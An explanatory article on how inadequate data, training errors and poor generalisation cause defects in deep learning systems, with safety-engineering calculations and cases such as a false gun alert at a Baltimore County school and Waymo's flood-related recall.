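# How poor generalisation, training errors and inadequate data cause defects in deep learning systems

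## What a defect in a deep learning system is

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples. To build a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, an engineer collects many images and marks the pedestrians in them, instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The engineer then runs a procedure that adjusts a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, until its answers match the marks. People use networks built this way to read medical scans, transcribe speech and help drive vehicles.

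Deep learning systems can fail in ways that older software did not. A network can run exactly as its programmers intended and still miss a person on the road. Its training data may have left out such people, its training may have gone wrong, or it may have learned a rule that holds only for cases like those in the data. A defect is a property of a system that makes it fall short of the required safety or performance. The word has a separate meaning in product liability law.

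### How training works

Supervised learning is training from examples with known answers. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) starts a supervised learning problem with a distribution over pairs of inputs and answers, a loss function, and a class of candidate functions. The candidates here are all the functions that one network can compute with different values of its adjustable numbers, called weights.

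Each training example pairs an input *x*, such as an image, with a label *y*, the answer the network should give. With weights *w*, the network turns the image into an output, for instance a probability of 0.9 that it shows a pedestrian. The loss is a number that measures how bad that output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the image does show a pedestrian, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The average loss over all *n* training examples is the empirical risk, or training loss:

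$$\hat{R}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Training usually begins with random weights. The procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the network's outputs and their average loss, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that loss. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. After many such steps the average loss is low, and the engineers freeze the weights.

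Training reduces the average loss, so rare cases have very little effect on it. Suppose 10 images out of 100,000 show a person in a wheelchair, and the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1 on all ten. Together they add only 0.00023 to the average loss, so getting them all right would hardly lower it.

### Generalisation, overfitting and distribution shift

In use, what counts is the loss on new cases. If *P* is the distribution that those cases come from, the generalisation error is the expected loss over it:

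$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell\big(f_w(x),\, y\big)\big]$$

Theorists also call this quantity the population risk, and some writers use "generalisation error" only for the gap between it and the training loss. Nobody can compute the population risk exactly, because nobody knows *P*. Engineers estimate it by setting some examples aside before training and measuring the average loss on these held-out examples. This estimate assumes that the training examples, the held-out examples and the cases in use are all independent draws from the same distribution.

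Even when the assumption holds, a network can overfit by fitting accidental details of the training examples. Its training loss is then low, but its generalisation error is much higher. Testing on held-out examples detects overfitting well, while theory helps less. Classical results limit the gap between training loss and generalisation error according to the size of the sample and the richness of the class of functions, but deep networks are so flexible that simple measures of richness predict failures that do not occur. Zhao notes that some of the limits are valid but numerically loose. An engineer who needs a figure for a particular network's generalisation error therefore depends on testing, which only covers the distribution that the test examples came from.

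Distribution shift occurs when the assumption fails, and it comes in three kinds. First, the inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a speech recogniser trained on recordings from quiet rooms is used in a moving car. Second, the frequencies of the labels may change. An app that guesses illnesses from symptoms, trained in winter when influenza is common, will diagnose influenza too often in summer, although its symptoms are the same in both seasons. Third, the relation between input and label may change. A program that estimates house prices, trained before a steep rise in the market, will give too low a price for the same house after the rise.

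Real shifts often combine several kinds of change. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reviews studies in which models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lost accuracy on images from other machines, and in which systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease did poorly on data from other hospitals. A new scanner mostly changes the inputs, but a new hospital may also bring patients with different rates of disease and doctors who follow different conventions for recording diagnoses. The same review describes a racing drone whose controller, trained by trial and error, beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily outflew the drone, a weakness that more laps on the old track would not have revealed.

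### Why there may be no wrong line of code

An ordinary bug is a place where a program doesn't do what its author intended. For example, a braking program might compare a speed in kilometres per hour with a limit in miles per hour. A programmer can find that line, correct it and show that the program now meets its specification.

A trained network has no such line for its behaviour. The code that multiplies inputs by weights is generic and may be flawless, but the behaviour depends on the weights, and a reviewer cannot check an individual weight against a requirement. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces this difficulty to the specification. Training data replace a detailed statement of what the system should do, because nobody can list the correct output for every possible input except in trivial applications. Even an instruction to detect pedestrians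 in the road leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance the system must detect one, and how much of the person may be hidden. Standard software checks look for errors such as division by zero. Burton finds that they apply to the programs that train and run a network but are poorly suited to errors caused by missing training data or a change in the surroundings.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an emergency braking system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a dangerous event back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. The paper assumes that the camera works, that its calibration is correct, and that every image arrives uncorrupted and in the right order. The tree still includes a failure to detect the relevant sign, which the paper labels as insufficient performance of the machine-learnt component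 rather than a random hardware failure.

Deep learning systems can still contain ordinary programming mistakes, such as training code that pairs images with the wrong labels. But unlike many bugs, this one causes no error message. The program runs to the end and produces a worse network.

### Fault, insufficiency and defect

People in different professions use the same few words for these problems differently. In software testing, *TOPOMAP* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2026) uses "failure" for an observed misbehaviour, such as one incorrect prediction, and "fault" for the underlying defect in the model. It also cites an earlier catalogue of real deep learning faults, compiled from developers' forums, code repositories and interviews. The catalogue defines a fault more narrowly, as an inadequacy for the task caused by a human mistake in development or training. That definition suits a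 catalogue of mistakes, but it excludes a network that competent people trained carefully and that still cannot do its task.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes its terms from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a general vocabulary of systems and software engineering. An error is a wrong state of the system or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, and a failure is an inability to perform as required. It also warns that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards and fields.

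Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) address different kinds of hazards in road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken part or a crashed program. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise without any such malfunction, which ISO (2022) considers especially relevant to machine learning. ISO 21448 calls the weakness that causes such a hazard a functional insufficiency. This can be a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign, or a limit of technical capability, such as the short range of a sensor.

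ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but treats them separately because they need different countermeasures. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that this separation creates extra work, because two sets of activities and documents have to be kept consistent. The boundary is also not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside a camera, which involves both a hardware fault and an environmental limit.

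*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) adopts a definition of insufficiency as a property of a trained network that harms its use in safety-relevant systems and is "inherent to the technology". The last condition is hard to reconcile with the paper's own account of causes, which includes biased data and poor labelling. Neither is inherent to the technology, and better work can often correct both.

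Terms for a single wrong output vary just as much. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) uses the ISO 26262 definition of "error", which is a discrepancy between a computed value and the true one. The table compares the terms.

| Who uses the terms | Weakness in the system | One wrong output | Dangerous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vita and colleagues | fault | failure | – |
| ISO, in ISO 21448 | functional insufficiency | output insufficiency | hazardous behaviour |
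| Czarnecki and Kuwajima | functional insufficiency | error | hazardous behaviour |
| Burton | insufficiency | erroneous output | safety-related failure |

Failure rates from two of these works may not measure the same thing. De Vita and colleagues count a single wrong prediction as a failure. Burton counts a wrong output as a safety-related failure only when later processing has not compensated for it and it can lead to an unsafe action. The terminology is still changing. ISO's specification *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) extends ISO 26262 to malfunctions of AI systems and ISO 21448 to their insufficiencies. A standard devoted to definitions, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), entered the work programme only on 7 October 2026.

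"Defect", as defined at the start, covers both faults and insufficiencies, whether or not anybody made a mistake. Every network gives some wrong outputs, so whether a system has a defect depends on a requirement for how often it may acceptably fail. A program that sorts holiday photographs and mistakes one cat in twenty for a dog may have no defect, while a pedestrian detector with the same error rate would have a serious one.

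### From source to harm

Defects of this kind have three main sources. The data may be inadequate because they omit or underrepresent conditions that the system will meet. There may be a training error, meaning a mistake in the labels, the data processing, the code or the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Or the network may generalise poorly, so that it handles its training examples but fails on others.

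If a car's pedestrian detector is trained on images with almost no wheelchair users, the network may respond only weakly to them. This may have no consequence for months. Then a wheelchair user crosses the road at dusk, which ISO calls a triggering condition, and the network does not detect a pedestrian. In Burton's model, other software may still catch the mistake, for example by comparing the output with a second calculation or checking that it is plausible. If it does not, the car keeps its speed when it should brake. This behaviour creates a hazard, which ISO defines as a potential source of harm. Harm occurs only if somebody is in the car's path and nobody can avert the collision in time.

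The conditions that trigger a wrong output can differ from those that turn it into an injury. In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's example, an obstacle's colour can affect what the camera records and so may contribute to a missed detection, but it does not affect whether a lack of braking causes harm. Road friction does not affect the camera image, but it helps determine whether the car can stop. The presence of the obstacle matters for both the missed detection and the harm. An engineer who studies only the detector will therefore overlook some of the conditions that make its mistakes dangerous.

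In 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, who draw on the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash investigation, the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Their account links these wrong outputs to her death, but it does not establish whether missing data, a training error or poor generalisation caused the misclassification.

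Often the sources of a defect cannot be cleanly separated, even with full information. One engineer may say that the data lacked wheelchair users. Another may answer that the network generalises badly, because a human driver who had never met a wheelchair on the road would recognise the person in it. If the images had been there but annotators had been told to mark only people on foot, the same weakness would have come from a training error. Each explanation calls for a different repair: collecting images, changing the model or how it learns, or correcting the labels. Pavlitska and colleagues similarly distinguish limitations that come from a network's "nurture", which better data or training can often remove, from those that come from its "nature", which are harder to resolve. In their risk assessment, the hazard from a lack of generalisation is a collision after the system fails to detect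 objects in unseen conditions, and the severity is fatal injury.

### Random and systematic errors

Two pedestrian detectors can make the same number of mistakes, but one can be far more dangerous. Suppose detector A misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, at random and independently from one frame to the next. The probability that it misses the same pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so this practically never happens. Detector B misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the rest, so its probability of missing a pedestrian ten times in a row is still 1%. At ten frames per second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres during those ten frames. A held-out test that evaluates frames one at a time would give both detectors the same score.

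B's errors are systematic: they recur whenever a certain kind of case occurs. Most real detectors fall somewhere between A and B, and a little algebra shows which end matters. Let *q* be the probability that the detector misses a particular pedestrian in one frame, and let *q* differ between pedestrians. If the frames are independent for any given pedestrian, the probability of missing a randomly chosen one ten times in a row is

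$$\mathbb{E}\big[q^{10}\big]$$

With the average of *q* fixed at 1%, the probability of ten misses in a row can be anywhere from 10⁻²⁰, when all pedestrians are equally hard to detect, to 10⁻², when all the misses fall on the same people. If the detector always misses one pedestrian in a thousand and misses everybody else in 0.9% of frames, the average miss rate is still about 1%. Roughly a tenth of these misses are systematic, but they account for almost all of the probability of ten misses in a row, which is one in a thousand. The assumption that frames are independent also favours the detector, since consecutive camera images look much alike and whatever caused a miss in one is probably still there in the next.

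Czarnecki and Kuwajima base their safety analysis on this point. A single missed detection may briefly interrupt braking, and the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. If the miss persists as the car approaches an obstacle, the car may become unable to compensate. They propose limiting, among other quantities, the total time for which an obstacle goes undetected during the approach, whether in one stretch or several. Burton likewise includes a maximum number of successive errors and an even spread of errors across classes of input among possible safety requirements, since an average failure rate doesn't determine either.

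Systematic errors weaken redundancy as well as repetition. A second network trained on the same images may well miss the same wheelchair users, so two detectors might protect them little better than one. "Random" and "systematic" have different meanings in ISO 26262, where a random failure typically comes from a part that degrades and a systematic one from a flaw in the design or the software.

Experiments with deliberate training mistakes suggest that such errors cluster. De Vita and colleagues tested deep learning systems in which a tool had introduced faults by altering how the models were built and trained. They grouped the test inputs by their features, without looking inside the networks. The inputs that exposed a fault tended to lie in a few groups, often in just one. Selecting 9% of the inputs by group exposed the faults with a probability of 100%, compared with 65% for the same number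 of inputs picked at random. Because the faults were artificial, the result is weaker evidence of how often errors cluster in systems that fail in service. It still gives testers a reason to count errors separately for each group of similar cases, because an average over the whole test set can look good while one group fails almost every time.

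## Setting out where the system must work and how often it may fail

Whether a wrong output counts as a defect depends on the system's requirements, so an engineer has to write them before anyone collects data or trains a network. The engineer describes the conditions in which the system must work, lists the ways it could hurt people in those conditions, and works out how often each kind of error can be allowed to happen.

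### From the operating domain to the network's errors

The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is required to work. Car makers usually call it the operational design domain. For an automated car, it might cover city streets with speed limits up to 40 mph, by day and night, in dry weather and moderate rain. The specification should also list excluded conditions, such as snow. Otherwise, it is unclear whether a crash in snow was caused by a defect in the car or a mistake by whoever sent it out.

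The engineer looks for hazards within that domain and traces each one back to the errors that could cause it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a six-stage method for this work. AMLAS produces a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. The paper's worked example is a network that finds stop signs in images from a car's camera.

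| Error by the network | Possible result | Requirement on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| It misses a stop sign | The car enters a junction at speed | Detect any sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| It reports a sign that is not there | The car brakes and the one behind hits it | Do so in fewer than 1% of frames |
| It puts a sign in the wrong place | The car stops on a motorway for a sign on the exit road | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

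Engineers derive such figures from requirements for the whole car. They decide how many stop signs it may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will meet in that distance gives the permissible probability of missing each one. The camera takes many images of a sign as the car approaches, so the engineers also work out in how many of them the system must detect the sign for the car to respond in time. The 80-metre figure depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road surface.

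Requirements like these can be judged only together with the software around the network. At ten frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames means a phantom stop sign every ten seconds on average. The car can tolerate this if later software brakes only after the network detects a sign in several frames, but a programmer who reduces that number to make the car react faster also makes the 1% limit unsafe. The 95% limit has to apply to each sign separately, because pooling the results for all signs would hide systematic misses.

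The second stage of AMLAS turns these requirements into something that machine learning engineers can measure. Paterson and colleagues require a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses, false detections and the overlap between an object's predicted and true outlines. Because fewer false detections can make up for more misses, the developers must also show that a network that reaches the minimum score meets all three of the original requirements.

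The network must keep that score across the operating domain. Paterson and colleagues suggest four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden, which gives 1,728 combinations. The list omits snow, which is reasonable only if the car stays off snowy roads. Domain experts choose the features and their ranges, so a condition that none of them thinks of will probably be missing from both the training data and the tests.

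ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires manufacturers to identify the hazards, find the weaknesses and triggering conditions that could lead to them, and then improve the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Manufacturers set the acceptance criteria and must justify them. Testing has to reduce both the hazardous scenarios they know about and those that nobody has yet discovered. ISO 21448 does not explicitly mention deep networks, but ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers the AI component. Developers derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, specify the data it needs, and use the evidence they gather to argue that it is safe. Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning.

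A risk assessment by Pavlitska and colleagues, from April 2026, is useful for deciding which weaknesses to examine first. It treats five limitations of the networks that interpret camera images in automated cars as both possible causes of accidents and openings for attackers. For accidents, the researchers rated the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises, and whether a driver could still prevent a crash. For attacks, they rated impact and feasibility. Lack of generalisation and lack of robustness, meaning sensitivity to small or deliberate changes in the input, received the worst ratings, with a high risk level for every attack scenario. Lack of explainability and implausible outputs, such as pedestrians floating in mid-air, received a medium level, and slow processing a medium or low one. The three researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and used no incident data,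 so the ratings cannot supply a failure rate.

### From a safety target to a miss probability

Safety targets usually limit harm per hour or per journey, while a test of a network counts wrong answers. The generalisation error connects the two if the loss is chosen suitably. Under the zero-one loss, a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The average of a set of ones and zeros is the proportion of ones, so the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer:

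$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_w(x)\neq y\}\big] = \Pr\big(f_w(x)\neq y\big)$$

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* proves this for networks that choose between two answers, and uses it to turn a limit on failures into a limit on generalisation error. The result does not hold for the logarithmic loss that engineers commonly use in training, so a low training loss is weak evidence that a network meets a safety target. The distribution *P* must also be that of the operating domain. A network's failure probability differs between dry roads and fog, so a figure for it is meaningful only for a stated domain.

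Suppose that a car may cause at most one harm in 10 million hours of driving. Once every 10 hours, on average, a pedestrian steps into its path, and one in ten of the pedestrians it fails to detect comes to harm. Let *T* be the permitted rate of harm, λ the rate of encounters, *h* the probability that a miss causes harm, and *p* the probability of a miss. Then λ*ph* must not exceed *T*, and

$$p \le \frac{T}{\lambda h} = \frac{10^{-7}}{0.1 \times 0.1} = 10^{-5}$$

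The network may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000. As a check, the car would encounter a million pedestrians in 10 million hours and miss ten of them, and one of those ten misses would lead to harm.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If pedestrians step out every hour instead of every ten hours, it tightens tenfold, to one in a million. The calculation above also allocates the whole target to missed pedestrians. If nine other hazards need an equal share, the limit tightens by the same factor.

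The figure for *h* is easy to get wrong. It has to describe the encounters that the network misses, which may not be typical ones. Rain at night makes a pedestrian harder to see and also lengthens the braking distance. When *p* and *h* vary from one encounter to the next, the rate of harm is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[ph] = \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\,\mathbb{E}[h] + \mathrm{Cov}(p,h)\big)$$

and the covariance is positive if the same conditions raise both. An engineer who estimates *h* from ordinary daytime encounters leaves that term out. If half of the actual misses cause harm, instead of one in ten, the limit on *p* falls to one in 500,000.

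An average limit also protects people unequally. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a wheelchair user, and the network misses 10% of wheelchair users and nobody else, its overall miss rate is one in 100,000, which meets the limit. But a wheelchair user in the car's path has a 1% chance of being harmed, 10,000 times the average. The requirement therefore needs a limit for each group of people and conditions, as well as an overall limit.

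So far *p* has been the probability of missing a pedestrian altogether, but a network analyses single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* shows how to convert one into the other, using an aircraft braking system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "No Entry" sign. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failure of the warning counts as minor, and US aviation guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree divides this allowance among the possible causes. With two signs on an average flight, the system is then allowed to miss a sign in 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations.

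The camera delivers 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more. If *p* is now the miss probability for one image and the images are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the target if *p* is at most about 0.124. The paper sets the limit at 0.1, where the formula gives about 5 missed signs in 100,000. A network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten thus appears good enough for a target of 2 in 10,000.

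That result depends almost entirely on the images being independent, which they are not, as the paper acknowledges. If the errors are systematic, so that the network misses every tenth sign in all 12 images and detects the rest, it still misses 10% of images but also 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. The paper argues that the formula only sets the requirement, and that testers must then check the system on realistic, correlated images. This is sound if they count missed signs as well as missed images. Proving that a system meets a very low failure rate can also take more test cases than anyone has.

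### False alarms

A detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one, so a requirement has to limit false alarms as well as misses. If a system screens *N* harmless images a day and wrongly reports something in a fraction *f* of them, it raises *Nf* false alarms a day. For example, a weapon detector that screens a million harmless images a day and wrongly reports a weapon in one of every 100,000 raises ten false alarms a day.

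This average holds even when the errors are related, because expected numbers still add up. Related errors do affect when the alarms arrive, since one oddly shaped umbrella may set off all ten in a minute. The number of images matters most, and it grows quickly. If 7,000 cameras each supplied one image per second, they would produce about 605 million images a day and, at the same error rate, some 6,000 false alarms. A school district that could accept only one false alarm a week from a million images a day would need an error rate of one in 7 million, which is 70 times lower than that of a detector that is right 99.999% of the time.

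Real weapons are rare, so most alarms will be false even with a very good detector. If a gun comes into view once in 100 days and the detector always finds it, ten false alarms a day still mean 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Engineers can raise the probability threshold for an alarm, but then the detector will miss more guns. The usual solution is to have people check the alarms. Safety then depends heavily on *h*, which is now the probability that a false alarm leads to harm. If one false alarm in 1,000 gets past the checks and brings armed police, ten false alarms a day will bring them about once every 100 days.

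In October 2025 a false alarm in Baltimore County, Maryland, brought armed police. The county's schools use Omnilert, a program that searches footage from existing security cameras for guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained safety staff review each alert immediately, then either cancel it or validate it and call the police. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

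On the evening of 20 October, four students were eating crisps outside Kenwood High School while they waited for a ride home from football practice. At 7:04 Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged one of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises the students' lawsuit, which says that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present and that Omnilert's monitoring staff passed the alert on. By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal nevertheless reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) retells the complaint, which describes eight officers, several with guns drawn,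 who made the four boys kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no weapon.

The Banner, a local news outlet, quotes the findings of Maryland's inspector general for education. The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the video, which could cause a user to overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand as well as the crisp packet, while a company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the packet. None of these accounts identifies the model behind the alert or shows whether missing data, a training error or poor generalisation caused the error.

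Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. The review worked and took two minutes, but the same design also sent the unreviewed alert to people who could call the police themselves, which led to the harm. An engineer who relies on human checks to keep *h* small has to trace every path from the alarm to the armed response, including paths nobody is supposed to use.

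The inspector general's figures also show how easily people misread false-alarm statistics. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools over two years required a call to the police. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives. Matthews objects that some of those alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even if the percentage were correct, it would be the share of alerts that were false, not the probability *f* that a harmless image sets off an alert. Calculating *f* would also require the number of harmless images that the software had screened.

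Omnilert also faces a complaint about the opposite error. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's pistol, and that the company had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. The second claim is, in effect, that the buyers never received a proper statement of the operating domain. No court has established either claim.

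### Narrowing the operating domain

If a system cannot meet its requirement everywhere, its maker can improve it or stop using it where it fails. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, chose the second option in spring 2026. On 20 April, one of its empty cars came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, explains that on faster roads the cars tend to slow for such water without stopping, and could lose control. Waymo estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect, as expected since they share software.

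Better flood detection alone would not have cured this defect, since the car had already detected the water. The recall report gives no cause, so it does not show whether a deep network decided to continue or whether the requirements specified what the car should do at a flood. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the incident by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required an amended report describing it.

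In the earlier calculation, such a restriction lowers λ but leaves *p* and *h* unchanged. If it keeps the cars away from 99 floods in 100, it cuts the risk a hundredfold within hours, and no retraining could safely do that so quickly. A car that meets the hundredth flood is as likely to drive into it as before. The restriction is clearly the right first response. Whether further fixes are needed depends on how well the operator can recognise the excluded condition in advance, and on what the car does if it meets that condition anyway.

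A ban on a particular road or on driving at night is easy to enforce, because a map or a clock shows where the boundary lies. It can be permanent if the service remains useful without those roads or hours. Floods are harder to exclude, because a forecast covers a district rather than a single dip in the road, and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* makes the surrounding system responsible for ensuring that a network receives only inputs from its domain. For floods, this means detecting them, which is the task that the restriction was meant to avoid. Narrowing the domain also only defers the problem when the excluded condition is one instance of a wider weakness. If Waymo's software tended to continue past other hazards that it had detected but could not assess, keeping it away from water would not prevent those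 failures. The recall report describes only the flooded lanes, and Waymo issued two further recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control.

Conditions can move outside the operating domain while cars are already on the road, as happened during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Waymo had reduced its fleet in advance because of the forecast, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One of the remaining cars still met water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car stopped and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. Several robotaxis caused traffic jams before Waymo suspended the service. Stopping was safer for the car than driving into the water, but it held up everyone behind, which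 could include an ambulance. The requirements therefore have to specify where a car should go after it stops at the edge of its operating domain, and how soon.

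## Collecting data that cover the conditions of use

Once engineers have written down the operating domain, they need training examples from every part of it. Data that are easy to record mostly repeat the same few conditions, so collecting more of them will not cover the domain. *SCOUT* (2025) notes that developers cannot practically expose a system to every unsafe event, so they also have to decide which gaps matter most.

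### How a large dataset can fall short

A dataset may be too small, but often it is large and unbalanced. *Cosmos 3* (2026) notes that recorded driving consists mostly of ordinary cruising. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving scenes, 88% of the scenarios take place during the day. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) therefore classes night driving as a rare case, although a robotaxi that runs around the clock drives every night.

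One source can also dominate a dataset. If nine-tenths of the images come from one sunny city, the network has little chance to learn how lane markings look in snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) warns that data gathered haphazardly from the internet are often biased, and recommends specifying the proportion of each condition as well as listing the conditions.

Other data are out of date before training begins. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets. A network trained on such data would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. Software that then predicts they will move at walking pace will miscalculate when they reach the car.

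Near-duplicates make a dataset look larger than it is. Suppose that 100,000 images come from 500 video clips, each with 200 frames. If ρ is the correlation between two frames of the same clip, for instance in whether the network detects the pedestrian, then *n* images in clips of *m* frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images for estimating an average. With ρ = 0.9, the 100,000 images are worth about 555. If frames from one clip end up in both the training data and the held-out test, they also make the test score look better than it should.

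### Turning the operating domain into a table

Engineers can find gaps in the data by dividing the operating domain into combinations of conditions and counting the independent scenes in each. The counts below are invented for a hypothetical pedestrian detector.

| Light and place | Walking | In a wheelchair | Pushing a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, at a crossing | 41,000 | 60 | 210 |
| Day, elsewhere | 9,000 | 4 | 35 |
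| Night, at a crossing | 5,200 | 3 | 12 |
| Night, elsewhere | 900 | 0 | 0 |

An engineer who checked the conditions one at a time or in pairs would miss the two empty cells. The data include 6,115 night scenes and 257 scenes with somebody pushing a bicycle, and they also include bicycles at night, bicycles away from crossings, and people away from crossings at night.

*nn-dependability-kit* (2018), a software toolkit, uses this pairwise check as an achievable substitute for covering every combination. The stop-sign detector in the previous section had 1,728 combinations of conditions but only 183 pairs, and each image covers 15 pairs. The check is therefore useful when there are too many combinations to collect data for all of them, but it cannot reveal a missing combination of three conditions.

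A single scene is also very little data for a cell. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, let engineers set a minimum number of examples according to the importance of each condition. With a minimum of 50, half of the twelve cells above have too few scenes.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) requires a record of each image's conditions before coverage can be counted. A clock can supply the time of day, but a person or another network has to record whether the image contains a bicycle, and errors in these records make the data appear to cover conditions that they do not. Sahu and Carlan (2024) mention in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that a coverage tool might generate absurd combinations, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so engineers should filter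 its suggestions by how likely they are in real life and how hard they are to obtain.

Developers can then use the formula λ*ph* from the previous section to decide which data to collect first. Suppose that a car meets 10,000 people walking over crossings by day for every person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing at night. It fails to detect one in 100,000 of the first group, and a tenth of those failures cause harm. It fails to detect one in five of the second group, and half of those failures cause harm. The expected harm is 0.01 from the first group and 0.1 from the second, so developers should collect data on the second group first, even though it is much rarer.

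Tables for real systems quickly become large. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) built one for a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They described each encounter by the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until their closest approach, and the previous advice. Dividing these five variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 ranges gives 55,296,000 cells. The researchers then ignored the previous advice and fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed, because that aircraft flew level in their scenarios. This left 192,000 cells.

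Next they removed cells that could not lead to a conflict. An aircraft that climbs or descends by at most 3,200 feet per minute covers about 53 feet per second. Since the researchers counted a vertical separation below 100 feet as a conflict, the largest altitude difference that matters with τ seconds left is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = 100 + 53.3\,\tau \ \text{feet}$$

up to the table's limit of 1,500 feet. Ten seconds before the closest approach, an aircraft more than about 630 feet above or below is out of reach. The researchers also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

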